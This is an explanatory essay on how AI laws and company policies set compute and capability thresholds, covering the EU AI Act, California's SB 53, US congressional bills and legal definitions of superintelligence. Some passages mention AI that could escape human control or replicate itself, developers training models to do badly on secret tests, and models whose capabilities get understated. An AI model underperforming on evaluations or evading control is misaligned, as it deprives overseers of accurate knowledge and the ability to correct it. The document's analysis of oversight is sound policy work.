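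No agreed test shows whether a model meets that description, so the Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing this threshold or learning that it will. It can then argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, for example because very many businesses use it.

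The Commission can amend the figure without a new law, to keep up with advances such as better algorithms and more efficient chips. Parliament and the Council can object, but the change doesn't need their approval.

### What applies after the 2026 changes

In June 2026, Parliament and the Council approved the Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments that mainly postponed the high-risk rules.

| Date | Rules that apply from then |
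|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain uses |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models, without fines |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules; enforcement of the rules for general-purpose models |
| 2 December 2026 | Bans added by the Omnibus |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk uses on the list (originally August 2026) |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk AI in regulated products (originally August 2027) |

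The European Parliament announced in *AI Act* (2026) that the new bans include one on "nudifier" apps, which make fake nude images of real people. This harm was already well known when legislators acted.

The EU can already enforce its rules for general-purpose AI models, but it must wait another year or more to enforce most of its high-risk rules, even though those cover existing uses. The main obstacle was a lack of technical standards, which tell a company in detail how to comply. The Commission asked Europe's standards bodies for them in 2023, but they missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published only one, on quality management, according to European Parliament Research. Developers of general-purpose models have no such standards either, but they can follow a code of practice.

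The legal scholar Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes more cosmetic than real. She thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the EU has only given itself more time. Her criticism seems fair about the postponed dates, since a hiring program will face much the same duties in December 2027 as it would have faced in August 2026. Job applicants have to wait 16 months longer for the protection.

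### Counting the operations

Developers can estimate the operations in a training run before it starts. Text enters a model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, the model performs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, to make its prediction. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. The total is therefore

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

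Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 operations. That is more than three times the EU's threshold but only a little over a third of California's 10^26. A model trained on the same amount of text would cross the EU's threshold at about 110 billion parameters and California's at about 1.1 trillion. For models that use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, only the active parameters count.

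The formula covers pre-training but leaves out most of the computation that comes after it. For reinforcement learning, a developer has to count the computation used both to generate the model's answers and to train the model on them. A model pre-trained with 9 × 10^25 operations would cross California's threshold if reinforcement learning added another 2 × 10^25.

### The American line at 10^26

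President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, introduced a threshold of 10^26 computing operations used in training. Companies training a model above it had to tell the federal government about the training, their security measures and the results of safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23, a thousandth of the general one. Both thresholds were to apply until the commerce secretary set better ones, but President Trump revoked the order before that happened.

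No model known at the time had reached 10^26 operations. Outside estimates put GPT-4, then the leading model, at about 2 × 10^25, above the EU's threshold. The American threshold therefore covered only expected models, while the EU's also covered the best existing one.

California's Senate Bill 53 kept the 10^26 figure. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a law firm's summary, explains that the count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes. The law covers a developer once it starts training a model that it intends to take past this threshold. The developer must publish a report when it releases the model and tell the state about serious safety incidents. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and send the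 state summaries of their risk assessments for models they use internally.

According to an analysis by the California Assembly, legislators narrowed the bill by raising the revenue figure from $100 million to $500 million, dropping a requirement for independent audits from 2030 and excluding foundation models below the compute line. They also removed the attorney general's power to adjust the definition by regulation. ArentFox Schiff's *California Enacts Comprehensive AI Safety Law* notes that the state's Department of Technology must recommend updates every year, and the department's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page invites comments on the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027. The department can only recommend changes, so legislators would have to pass a new law to alter a figure.

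New York's RAISE Act, as legislators passed it in June 2025, covered models whose training took more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million in computing. It also covered models made by distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one, if the distillation cost more than $5 million. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025, she and the legislature agreed on amendments that brought it close to California's law. The amendments kept the threshold of 10^26 operations and replaced the cost test with a revenue test of $500 million. Illinois has since enacted a law on frontier models too, as AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports.

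| Law | Line | Operations that count | Who can change the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | All work to improve the model before release, including making synthetic training data | European Commission, subject to objection |
| Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | 10^26; 10^23 for biological data | Training, without further detail | Commerce secretary |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26; heavier duties above $500 million in revenue | Original training and later changes, including reinforcement learning | State legislature |
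| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | 10^26, with a revenue test of $500 million | Training | State legislature |

The EU and California laws count training computation slightly differently. If a developer has a large model write textbooks and then trains a smaller model on them, the EU's count for the smaller model includes the computation used to write the textbooks, while California's definition doesn't mention that computation.

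### How the stand-in ages

A compute threshold works only while the same number of operations produces roughly the same ability, and better algorithms steadily reduce the number needed. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., December 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a developer who needs 10^26 operations to reach a given ability would need 1.7 × 10^25 a year later and less than 10^25 after about 16 months. A model just over California's threshold of 10^26 could then have an equally capable successor below the EU's threshold of 10^25.

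The sixfold rate may not hold for every developer. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, notes that many new methods help large training runs much more than small ones. In an example with invented numbers, one method makes a training run of 10^20 operations 1.1 times as efficient and a run of 10^25 operations four times as efficient. A university with a small budget would then catch up more slowly than the formula implies.

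Our World in Data, using figures from Epoch AI, reports that the computation used to train notable AI models has grown about 4.3-fold a year since 2010. The highest estimate is for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, at 9.4 × 10^26 floating-point operations, which is 94 times the EU's threshold.

These two trends require a regulator to move the threshold in opposite directions, depending on its purpose. If the purpose is to catch every model that could help someone make a pathogen, the threshold has to fall as algorithms improve. Starting from 10^26, it would be at 2.8 × 10^24 after two years, which a model with only 31 billion parameters would reach if trained on 15 trillion tokens. If the purpose is to catch only the most advanced models, the threshold has to rise with the size of training runs, to about 1.8 × 10^27 over the same two years, which is more than 600 times the lower figure.

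The AI Act leaves the Commission to choose whether to raise or lower the threshold. Its definition of high-impact capabilities refers to the most advanced models, which suggests raising the threshold, but it also gives algorithmic improvement as a reason for changing it, which suggests lowering it. California's legislators at least anticipated the problem, stating in SB 53's findings, reproduced in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53* (2025), that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier may later pose significant catastrophic risk and need further legislation.

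### Kaplan's disclosure

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, gave the first good evidence of how far this had gone at a leading company. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), he wrote that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and that public estimates of their training compute had typically been too high. The estimate for GPT-6 Astra may also be too high.

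The figure appears comparable with California's. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong, cites a clarification from Anthropic's Sam McCandlish that the figure includes post-training. If so, most of the year's Claude models were not "frontier models" under SB 53, although some were in the ordinary sense. The law therefore did not require Anthropic to publish reports on those models. Anthropic publishes such reports anyway, but it could stop doing so for these models.

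California's law probably still covers Anthropic. One model above 10^26 operations is enough to make a company a frontier developer, and Kaplan said only that "most" of the models were below that line. Vladimir Nesov, another participant in the discussion, thinks that the company's largest models, Mythos and Fable, exceeded it. He now guesses that the smaller Claude Opus 4 models had about 450 billion active parameters and 60 training tokens for each, or 27 trillion tokens in total. By the formula above, training such a model would take 7.3 × 10^25 operations, which is outside California's definition but well inside the EU's. Kaplan also wrote that many of the models used "considerably less" than 10^26, but a model would have to use less than a tenth of that to avoid the EU's presumption.

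The disclosure matters beyond these two laws, because some plans for international agreements depend on finding every computing centre large enough to train a dangerous model. One proposal, called Plan A, would make new algorithms public, on the assumption that inspectors were watching every centre where they could be exploited. The forum user backslashN fears that unmonitored centres are already large enough to train a dangerous model, or soon will be. Nesov replies that this depends on how much computation the most dangerous abilities need, and guesses that a model like the first version of Fable would still take about 10^26 operations with this year's better methods.

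Kaplan's post was about a different measure, pretraining loss, which shows how badly a model predicts text after pretraining. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed that companies set common limits on loss and not cross each one until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Better algorithms and more chips both lower the loss, so a limit on loss would not become outdated as a limit on operations does. But loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, which teaches models to write code and solve scientific problems, so two models with the same loss could differ greatly in what they can do. Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks to basing a limit on it.

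### Compute as a first filter

Defenders of compute thresholds can accept all this and still want to keep them, mainly because of timing. A company has to reserve chips and electricity well before a large training run, so it knows in advance roughly how many operations the run will take, but nobody can test a model's abilities before it is trained. A rule based on operations can therefore make a developer prepare its security and testing early enough, as the AI Act does by requiring notice once a company knows it will cross the threshold.

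A threshold is also easy to apply. Thousands of companies build AI products, and nearly all of them can immediately tell that they are far below 10^25 operations, so regulators can concentrate on a handful of developers. Bommasani and colleagues considered training compute the most attractive of the thresholds based on cost, but advised combining it with other measures for most purposes. SB 53 partly does this by adding revenue, although revenue is a better indicator of whether a company can afford the paperwork than of whether its model is dangerous.

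A developer can know a model's compute figure much more easily than anyone else can check it. About half of the notable models in Epoch AI's database have no compute figure, and many of those are among the newest leading models. An inspector who knew how many chips a company had used, and for how long, would still need to know whether the chips were working with 8-bit or 16-bit numbers. Chips usually handle 8-bit numbers about twice as fast, and Nesov puts the ratio at 4.4 for Nvidia's Rubin chips, but the laws count an operation on either as one operation. An inspector who didn't know which had been used could get an estimate that was wrong by a factor of four.

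The filter also fails for narrow models. SB 53 and the EU's presumption apply only to general models, so a specialised program for designing viruses would escape both, however many operations its training took. Biden's order addressed this with its lower threshold for biological data, which neither California nor the EU copied.

A threshold that covers a harmless model creates some unnecessary testing and paperwork for its developer, but one that misses a dangerous model may leave the authorities unaware of it until something goes wrong. This is an argument for setting the threshold low, keeping the initial duties light and letting officials add models that fall below it. The AI Act comes closer to this than SB 53 because its threshold is lower and the Commission can change it or add smaller models individually. However, the Act's duties above the threshold are not especially light, and harmless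 models become more likely to face them as ordinary training runs grow.

California is still deciding which companies its AI rules should cover. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, lists this choice among the design decisions that will shape how the state manages AI risks for years. A week later, a state report recommended baseline safety standards for all AI companies, as well as powers to order the shutdown of dangerous models and to limit AI that designs its own successors, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). If the legislature adopts those standards, a company could not avoid them by keeping its training below 10^26 operations.

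## Rules triggered by what a model can do

A developer can keep a highly capable model below a compute threshold by training it efficiently. A capability threshold avoids this problem because it depends on what the model can do. If a model can do X, its developer must take precaution Y. *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which announced a rewrite of the company's safety policy in February, calls these rules "conditional, or if-then, commitments". Anthropic published its first set of such commitments in September 2023. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the policies of 12 companies, including Microsoft, Meta and Nvidia, and lists capability thresholds first among their common elements.

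### The parts of a conditional commitment

*Safety standards*, an essay on how a national regulator might set such rules, gives a simple example. If an AI system can replicate itself without human help, its developer must spend at least 5 percent of the training cost on security audits, over one month, before deploying it. For a model that cost $200 million to train, that would be $10 million. Applying even this short rule requires an exact description of the ability, a test for it, a safety margin, a precaution and someone to decide whether the model has crossed the threshold.

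Capability thresholds are hard to word precisely. Anthropic's February policy set a threshold for AI that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. Readers pointed out that this could mean either that AI capabilities improved twice as fast or that each researcher got twice as much done. Anthropic (2026) explains in its log of policy changes that it meant the first, and it clarified the text in April. Progress is harder to double than researchers' output, because researchers who work twice as fast still have to wait for their experiments. The distinction may soon matter, because METR's November estimate of a twofold speed-up at Anthropic is close to the threshold, although METR may not have been comparing it with the 2018–2024 rate.

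A test can miss an ability if the testers elicit it badly. Anthropic admitted in October 2024 that some of its tests had left out basic techniques, such as having the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. It thought the risk of having seriously underestimated its models was low.

Because tests are imperfect and models improve between them, precautions should begin some way below the dangerous level. Anthropic's first policy called for a buffer large enough that a model cleared by the tests would stay below the threshold even after a combined sixfold increase in computing power and algorithmic efficiency. If algorithms become six times as efficient each year and the computing power used in training runs grows 4.3-fold, as the estimates for compute thresholds suggest, a leading developer would use up that buffer in six to seven months.

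In a 2024 policy update, Anthropic conceded that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish the sixfold buffer, and that no available technique could predict the buffer with confidence. It had relied on observation and rough predictions. The same update lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six. The 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to deploy a model under its ordinary safeguards if the model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. This standard is easier to comply with than a sixfold buffer, but outsiders can hardly check whether a model meets it.

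Most of the precautions either protect a model's weights, the file of parameters that a thief could copy and run without any safeguards, or limit what users can get the model to do. Anthropic based its levels of protection loosely on the US government's biosafety levels, which require stricter containment for more dangerous microbes. According to METR, the company policies also include conditions for halting deployment when a dangerous ability appears before the safeguards are ready.

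Under Anthropic's 2024 policy, the chief executive and a "responsible scaling officer" made the final decision on whether a model had crossed a capability threshold. In the forum discussion of *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, one participant objected that a chief executive has a huge incentive to deploy. Another replied that the two officials would only approve or reject a report arguing that the model was below the threshold. This limited role gives the chief executive less discretion but doesn't remove the conflict of interest, since rejecting the report could still cost the company money.

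### How people with different forecasts can agree

Suppose one legislator expects that within a year a model will be able to design a new pathogen, and another thinks no model ever will. They will not agree to make every developer buy costly security now, but they may well agree to require it once a model has that ability. The sceptic expects the only cost to be testing, and the worried legislator gets protection when it becomes necessary. They also do not have to renegotiate the law each time forecasts change. In 2026, forecasts moved by a year or more within months.

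Rules triggered by capability work best for precautions that developers can adopt quickly. If securing a data centre against a foreign intelligence service takes two years, and the ability that triggers the rule might appear within one, developers have to start before any model reaches the threshold. The sceptic then has to accept spending on security that may never be needed, and the two legislators again disagree about timing. They may try to settle this by adjusting the safety margin, but a wide margin also requires spending the money earlier.

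They also have to agree on which ability is dangerous and what would make it safe enough. A conditional rule doesn't help with either question, and Anthropic's experience with weapons shows how much can depend on which ability is considered dangerous.

### Anthropic's threshold for chemical and biological weapons

Anthropic's 2026 policy has separate thresholds for known and novel weapons. According to *CB Threat Models*, a set of notes on the policy, a model crosses the lower threshold, for known weapons, if it can "significantly help" people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make or obtain these weapons and use them to catastrophic effect. According to the notes, Claude Mythos Preview has probably crossed it, partly because its specific advice saves even experts a good deal of time.

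The dispute concerns the higher threshold, for novel weapons. *Canada and Europe Need a Way to See the AI* (Bello, 2026) recounts how Anthropic changed it. The threshold originally covered models that could "significantly help" certain groups create and deploy chemical and biological weapons. In the April 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic acknowledged that the new model already met this description "under a very literal reading", but said it did not reach the level of risk the threshold was meant to capture.

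Both statements could be true. A model that saves a team of experts several weeks of reading has significantly helped them, even if they would have succeeded without it or will still fail in the laboratory. Presumably Anthropic was worried about a model that makes the difference between failure and success, but its wording didn't require that.

On 26 May, Anthropic replaced the threshold. The one-line explanation in its log was that the new text would "better track the threat model of concern", meaning the particular way the company fears a model could contribute to a catastrophe. Anthropic published the new policy with a marked-up comparison to the old one.

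The French non-profit CeSIA, which Bello quotes, concluded that a "safety floor that each lab can move on its own isn't a floor". This objection applies however good the new wording is, because a company that can revise a threshold after its model meets it is bound only for as long as it wants to be. Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* argues that even a developer that cares about safety faces investor pressure to weaken commitments that reduce returns.

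Anthropic has a reasonable defence. It disclosed the problem itself, and staff and regulators will learn to ignore a threshold that catches models posing little added danger. Legislatures also amend badly worded laws. But a company can't usually rewrite a law it may have broken, and the sequence of events here makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether Anthropic was correcting its rule or backing away from it. They would need to see the evidence behind Anthropic's judgment that Opus 4.7 posed less risk than the threshold was meant to catch.

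Either an outside body with a veto over changes or a rule that new wording applies only to future models would address much of CeSIA's complaint. Anthropic took a step towards outside scrutiny in April, when it authorised its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees elect most of the board, to request external reviews of its risk reports and approve the reviewers. However, the log records no similar power over the thresholds.

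### Thresholds in official documents

Governments have adopted the idea of a capability threshold but have mostly avoided setting one in public. The EU's code of practice, which developers can follow to meet the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models, specifies the risks but lets companies set the thresholds. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, lists four risks that every company following the code must manage: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Each company writes its own safety framework and gives the EU's AI Office a report on each model by the time of its release.

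The code calls for risk tiers "defined in terms of model capabilities", as Bello notes, but each company sets its own. A developer can't leave biological weapons out of its framework, but it can decide how much help with them is too much, so two companies could place equally dangerous models in different tiers. The code still improves on a purely voluntary policy, because an official receives the framework and can ask why it has changed.

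In June 2026, President Trump's Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), told US officials to develop a classified process for measuring how well AI models can attack and defend computer systems. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency, decides which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models" after consulting other officials. Developers can ask whether a model they are still building qualifies. If it does, they can give the government access for up to 30 days before they release it to other "trusted partners", whom they choose together with the government.

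*Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) explains that the order does not define a covered frontier model beyond this. The order gave officials until 1 August to determine the threshold. Keeping the tests secret makes it harder for a developer to train a model to do badly on them, and avoids telling foreign hackers what the NSA considers difficult. But it also prevents legislators and competing companies from checking whether the NSA treats similar models alike. Because the designation depends only on cyber capabilities, a model that was excellent at designing pathogens but mediocre at hacking would not qualify.

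The scheme is voluntary, and the order rules out using it to create a licence requirement. The Congressional Research Service warned of gaps if major developers decline to take part, if the criteria are too narrow or if 30 days is too short to find the risks. The government has gone further than the order suggests. The same analysis mentions that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. By December, *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) described a bill that makes release conditional on official approval as "in effect formalizing" the administration's current approach.

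An international version exists only as a proposal, the Finland-Norway Call for Control of Frontier AI Models. Its supporters, who come from 29 countries and the European Commission and include Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, want a body that could "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". Bello welcomes the initiative but points out that states cannot act together on a threshold unless they have jointly defined it and know that a model has crossed it. Fudan University and Shanghai AI Laboratory reached conflicting results on whether two models could replicate themselves, which suggests that such a body would also need its own testers, or at least a rule about whose tests count.

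### FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE

Congress has moved towards mandatory rules. In September 2026, a coalition including Consumer Reports and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund asked Senate leaders for binding safety standards set by the government rather than AI companies, mandatory independent audits, and freedom for states to go further, in a letter published by the advocacy group ARI (2026). By early December there were three serious proposals. According to Hashim and colleagues, each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to oversee evaluations of advanced AI, let the government block dangerous models, and leave stronger state laws in place.

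| | FRONTIER, as revised in November | MONITOR | SAFE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan, a Democrat | Sen. Adam Schiff, a Democrat | Reps. Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican |
| Who evaluates | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Main control | Review of companies' own safety frameworks | Official approval before release | Government safety standards, tested before internal or external use |
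| AI that improves AI | A category of catastrophic risk | No direct limit | Possible limits on the pace of development |

FRONTIER is the oldest and the least prescriptive. *Congress moves at tech pace* reports that Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte introduced the first version on 23 July, and that it sorted developers into three tiers by computing power, revenue and spending. Capability therefore affected only how an evaluator would judge companies, not which ones the bill covered. Policy Gradients, a publication of the Foundation for American Innovation, describes the procedure. Licensed verifiers assess whether each of the largest developers has a framework that would adequately reduce catastrophic risk if followed, and a separate auditor certifies that the company follows it. The Commerce Department steps in only when a model presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A summary from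 the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026) puts the maximum penalty for breaking the bill's reporting rules at $1 million per violation per day.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), in its July text, used "adequately" in an unusual sense. It required enough mitigation for a model's anticipated benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a verifier expected a model to add $500 billion to the economy and thought a catastrophe would cost $10 trillion. If the verifier compared the expected benefit with the expected loss, the model could be released with a 4 percent chance of catastrophe, an expected loss of $400 billion, but not with a 6 percent chance. A capability threshold requires a test of what the model can do. This standard also requires an estimate of the probability of disaster, which nobody can measure well, and it allows more risk from models with larger anticipated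 benefits.

According to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), Trahan released a revision in November that added a category of catastrophic risk from recursive self-improvement, in which AI trains a more powerful successor by itself. Obernolte had not formally signed on to it by early December. The revision still contains no binding federal safety standards, so it does not meet the coalition's main demand.

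Schiff announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, in a press release carried by Targeted News Service. A developer would need a licence for each advanced model before releasing it. This puts the burden of proof on the company, whereas a regulator that can only intervene in an emergency has to show that the danger exists. But the requirement would not cover models that companies use only internally, which include the systems most likely to speed up AI research.

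SAFE explicitly covers internal use. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) described the plan on 19 November, and a discussion draft followed within two weeks. Developers would have to meet government standards before using a model, even internally, and the commerce secretary could block its release. They would also be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. Hashim considers SAFE the strongest of the three bills.

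Its most novel provision would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, require companies to specify and keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities", or on the inputs to developing frontier models. CAISI could also require "specified levels of meaningful human oversight". Hashim thinks these powers are enough to ban fully automated AI research.

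Unlike an ordinary capability threshold, a limit on growth doesn't require officials to know in advance which ability will be dangerous. Suppose CAISI allowed a company's best models to double their METR time horizon no more than once every seven months. After a year, the horizon would be about 89 hours, instead of the roughly 270 implied by METR's latest trend, and testers would have more time to examine each increase.

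The limit would need a scale that keeps working as models improve, but METR's earlier tests had stopped giving reliable results for the best models by May. A company might also understate what its models could do, which is one reason to have government evaluators on site. CAISI would have to choose between a limit on each company and a limit on the frontier as a whole. If every company had to advance at the same slow rate, those that were behind could never catch up, and the law would protect the leaders from competition.

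Hashim thinks the bill's biggest problem is time. The commerce secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take effect only after 18 months. If METR's horizon kept doubling every 3.6 months, it would double five times in that period, from 27 hours to more than 860, or about five months of full-time work. The wait may be longer, because the bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before its term ends on 3 January 2027, and the sponsors would then have to reintroduce it in the new Congress.

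### Precautions without a trigger

Developers can also act before a model crosses any threshold. In February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached one of its thresholds for automating AI research, but said that ruling this out with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgment than it would like. It had therefore promised to write a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, without waiting to resolve that doubt.

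Anthropic went much further on 30 November. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei announced that the company had delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment (making models pursue the goals people intend). He said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on capabilities. In April, the company had stated in its policy that it could pause development even when the policy didn't require it.

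In *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (December 2026), the AI Futures Project's forecasters gave a median estimate that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by two to three days. Much of the difference is probably because Anthropic's smaller-scale research and work at other companies continue during the delay.

The estimate does not measure how well the six weeks will serve their stated purpose. If better security stops someone from stealing the next model, the delay will have been worthwhile even if dangerous capabilities arrive no later. But a pause by one company does very little to slow AI down, and it puts only that company at a disadvantage. Under SAFE, CAISI could impose a limit on all frontier developers at once, so a company that slowed down would not fall behind its competitors.

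## Legal definitions of AGI and superintelligence

A rule based on computing power or a tested ability does not need the terms "AGI" and "superintelligence", but some laws, bills and contracts use them. Someone then has to decide whether a particular system meets the definition. The necessary precision depends on the consequences of that decision. A committee can study AGI without an exact definition, but a developer who could go to prison for building superintelligence needs to know beforehand what counts as superintelligence.

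The table below applies seven texts to a spam filter, a frontier model of December 2026, and an imaginary system that is better than all humans at everything. The texts are two sections of the US defence act for 2026, two bills in Congress, the executive order that renamed AI, a contract between OpenAI and Microsoft, and a public statement calling for a ban. Several of the classifications required judgment.

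| Text | What it covers | Spam filter | Frontier model | Better than all humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defence act, section 1533 | Widely used Pentagon systems that affect important computer networks | Possibly | Yes, if enough staff use it | Only once in operational use |
| Defence act, section 1535 | AI "more advanced than any existing" systems | No | Depends on the date of comparison | Yes |
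| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Autonomous AI at human level in "most domains or tasks" that might escape control | No | Probably not | Yes |
| Sanders-Casar bill | AI at human level in "a broad range of domains or tasks" | No | Probably | Yes |
| Renaming order | Whatever federal law already calls AI | Yes | Yes | Almost certainly |
| OpenAI-Microsoft contract, 2025 terms | AGI, once an expert panel had verified it | No | No | Yes, if OpenAI declared it and the panel agreed |
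| Statement on Superintelligence | AI far better than all humans at nearly all mental tasks | No | No | Yes |

### Two sections of the defence act

Congress dealt with existing and expected AI separately in the defence act for 2026, which became law in December 2025. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533* (2025), from AGORA's database of AI laws, covers models that the Pentagon uses. By June 2027, a team under the department's chief AI officer must write a standard method for assessing models, and the department must use it on every "major" system by 1 January 2028. A system is major if at least 500 of the department's users rely on it each year, it supports military or administrative work, and it affects an information system whose compromise would do serious harm.

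None of these criteria measures intelligence. A spam filter on the Pentagon's email could meet them all, since an intruder who got into the email system could do a lot of damage. A superintelligence that the Pentagon was still testing would not meet them, because the section excludes systems not yet deployed for operational use.

*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* (AGORA, 2025) created the Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee. The deputy secretary of defence and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff lead it, and the second-ranking officers of the armed services sit on it. The committee must write policy for systems "more advanced than any existing advanced artificial intelligence systems", including any that "approach or achieve" AGI. It must also study technologies that could lead to AGI, such as AI agents and chips modelled on the brain. Its other duties are to assess whether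 rival countries are pursuing AGI and to work out how human commanders could override such systems.

Congress did not define AGI in the section or specify when a system has to be "existing". If the comparison is with systems that existed in December 2025, when the act became law, the committee's remit already covers the frontier models of December 2026. If the comparison is with whatever systems exist at the time, no released model can ever qualify. This vagueness does little harm, because the committee only plans and advises, and its members can choose a working definition.

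The committee had to exist by 1 April 2026 and meet at least every three months, so it should have met at least twice by early December. Little about its work is public, so outsiders can't yet judge what it has done or confirm that it has met. The deputy secretary must report the committee's findings to Congress by 31 January 2027 and publish the unclassified part.

The committee's mandate ends on 31 December 2027, one day before the Pentagon's assessments of its major systems are due. If METR's time horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will have grown about twelvefold by then. Some of the models that the Pentagon assesses as current systems will be ones that today fall under the committee's work on future AI. If the department wants to keep using the committee's advice, it will have to incorporate that advice into its other work.

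### Two bills on superintelligence

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. The bill would require developers to put advanced AI systems through a Department of Energy testing programme before deploying them, with fines of at least $1 million a day for those who refused. Testers would look for signs of several dangers, including superintelligence.

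The bill defines artificial superintelligence as a system that meets all three of its conditions or could easily be modified to meet them. The conditions are that the system works autonomously for long periods in open-ended settings, matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across "most domains or tasks", and is potentially able to change itself in ways that could escape human control. A frontier model of December 2026 arguably meets the first condition, since METR measures time horizons of up to 27 hours. It probably fails the second, because agents still need help with much ordinary office and research work.

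A mistake about whether a model is superintelligent would not change its developer's duty to submit it for testing, which depends on a threshold of 10^26 training operations. Because of this threshold, the bill would not cover most of the Claude models of 2026, and California's law does not cover them either.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went much further in September 2026. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, describes a bill that would ban anyone from developing or deploying superintelligence. A new cabinet-level agency would enforce the ban and supervise the destruction of any existing superintelligence. People who broke the law could get up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face the "corporate death penalty", which usually means the state dissolves them.

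Sanders and Casar define superintelligence in nearly the same language as Hawley and Blumenthal, but with two changes that make it much easier for a system to qualify. First, the system has to "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across "a broad range" of domains or tasks, while the older bill requires "most". Second, meeting this test is enough by itself. A system that doesn't meet it would still qualify if it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

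On an ordinary reading, the definition already covers existing models. The summary does not specify whether "human" performance means that of an average adult or an expert. Frontier models match an average adult at translation, programming, mathematics, summarising documents and answering medical questions, which most people would call a broad range. The ban also covers any system that somebody can "easily" modify to reach the threshold. Better elicitation can raise a model's score a lot, so a developer could not rely on a low score to show that a model is legal.

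The rest of the summary suggests that the sponsors had something more advanced in mind. They propose a separate pause on "advanced AI" until the new agency has rules and a review process, and they want the agency to monitor frontier systems and remove dangerous abilities. There would be little left to pause or monitor if every frontier model were already illegal. A court might accept that argument and read the definition narrowly, but lawyers could hardly advise a company to rely on this when the risk is 20 years in prison.

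The sponsors argue that superintelligence endangers everyone, so the law should treat it like nuclear weapons, which carry similar penalties for unlawful development. They would also make it US policy to seek a worldwide ban through agreements and export controls. Sanders has since called AI a "national emergency", according to *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026). Some people who build the technology share the worry, including Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, who finds it hard to imagine humanity controlling a superintelligence "1000x smarter and more capable than humans in every field" (Giella, 2026). But Wang was describing a system far beyond the bill's threshold, so his warning supports banning such a system much more than it supports banning a model that is as good as an average person at many things.

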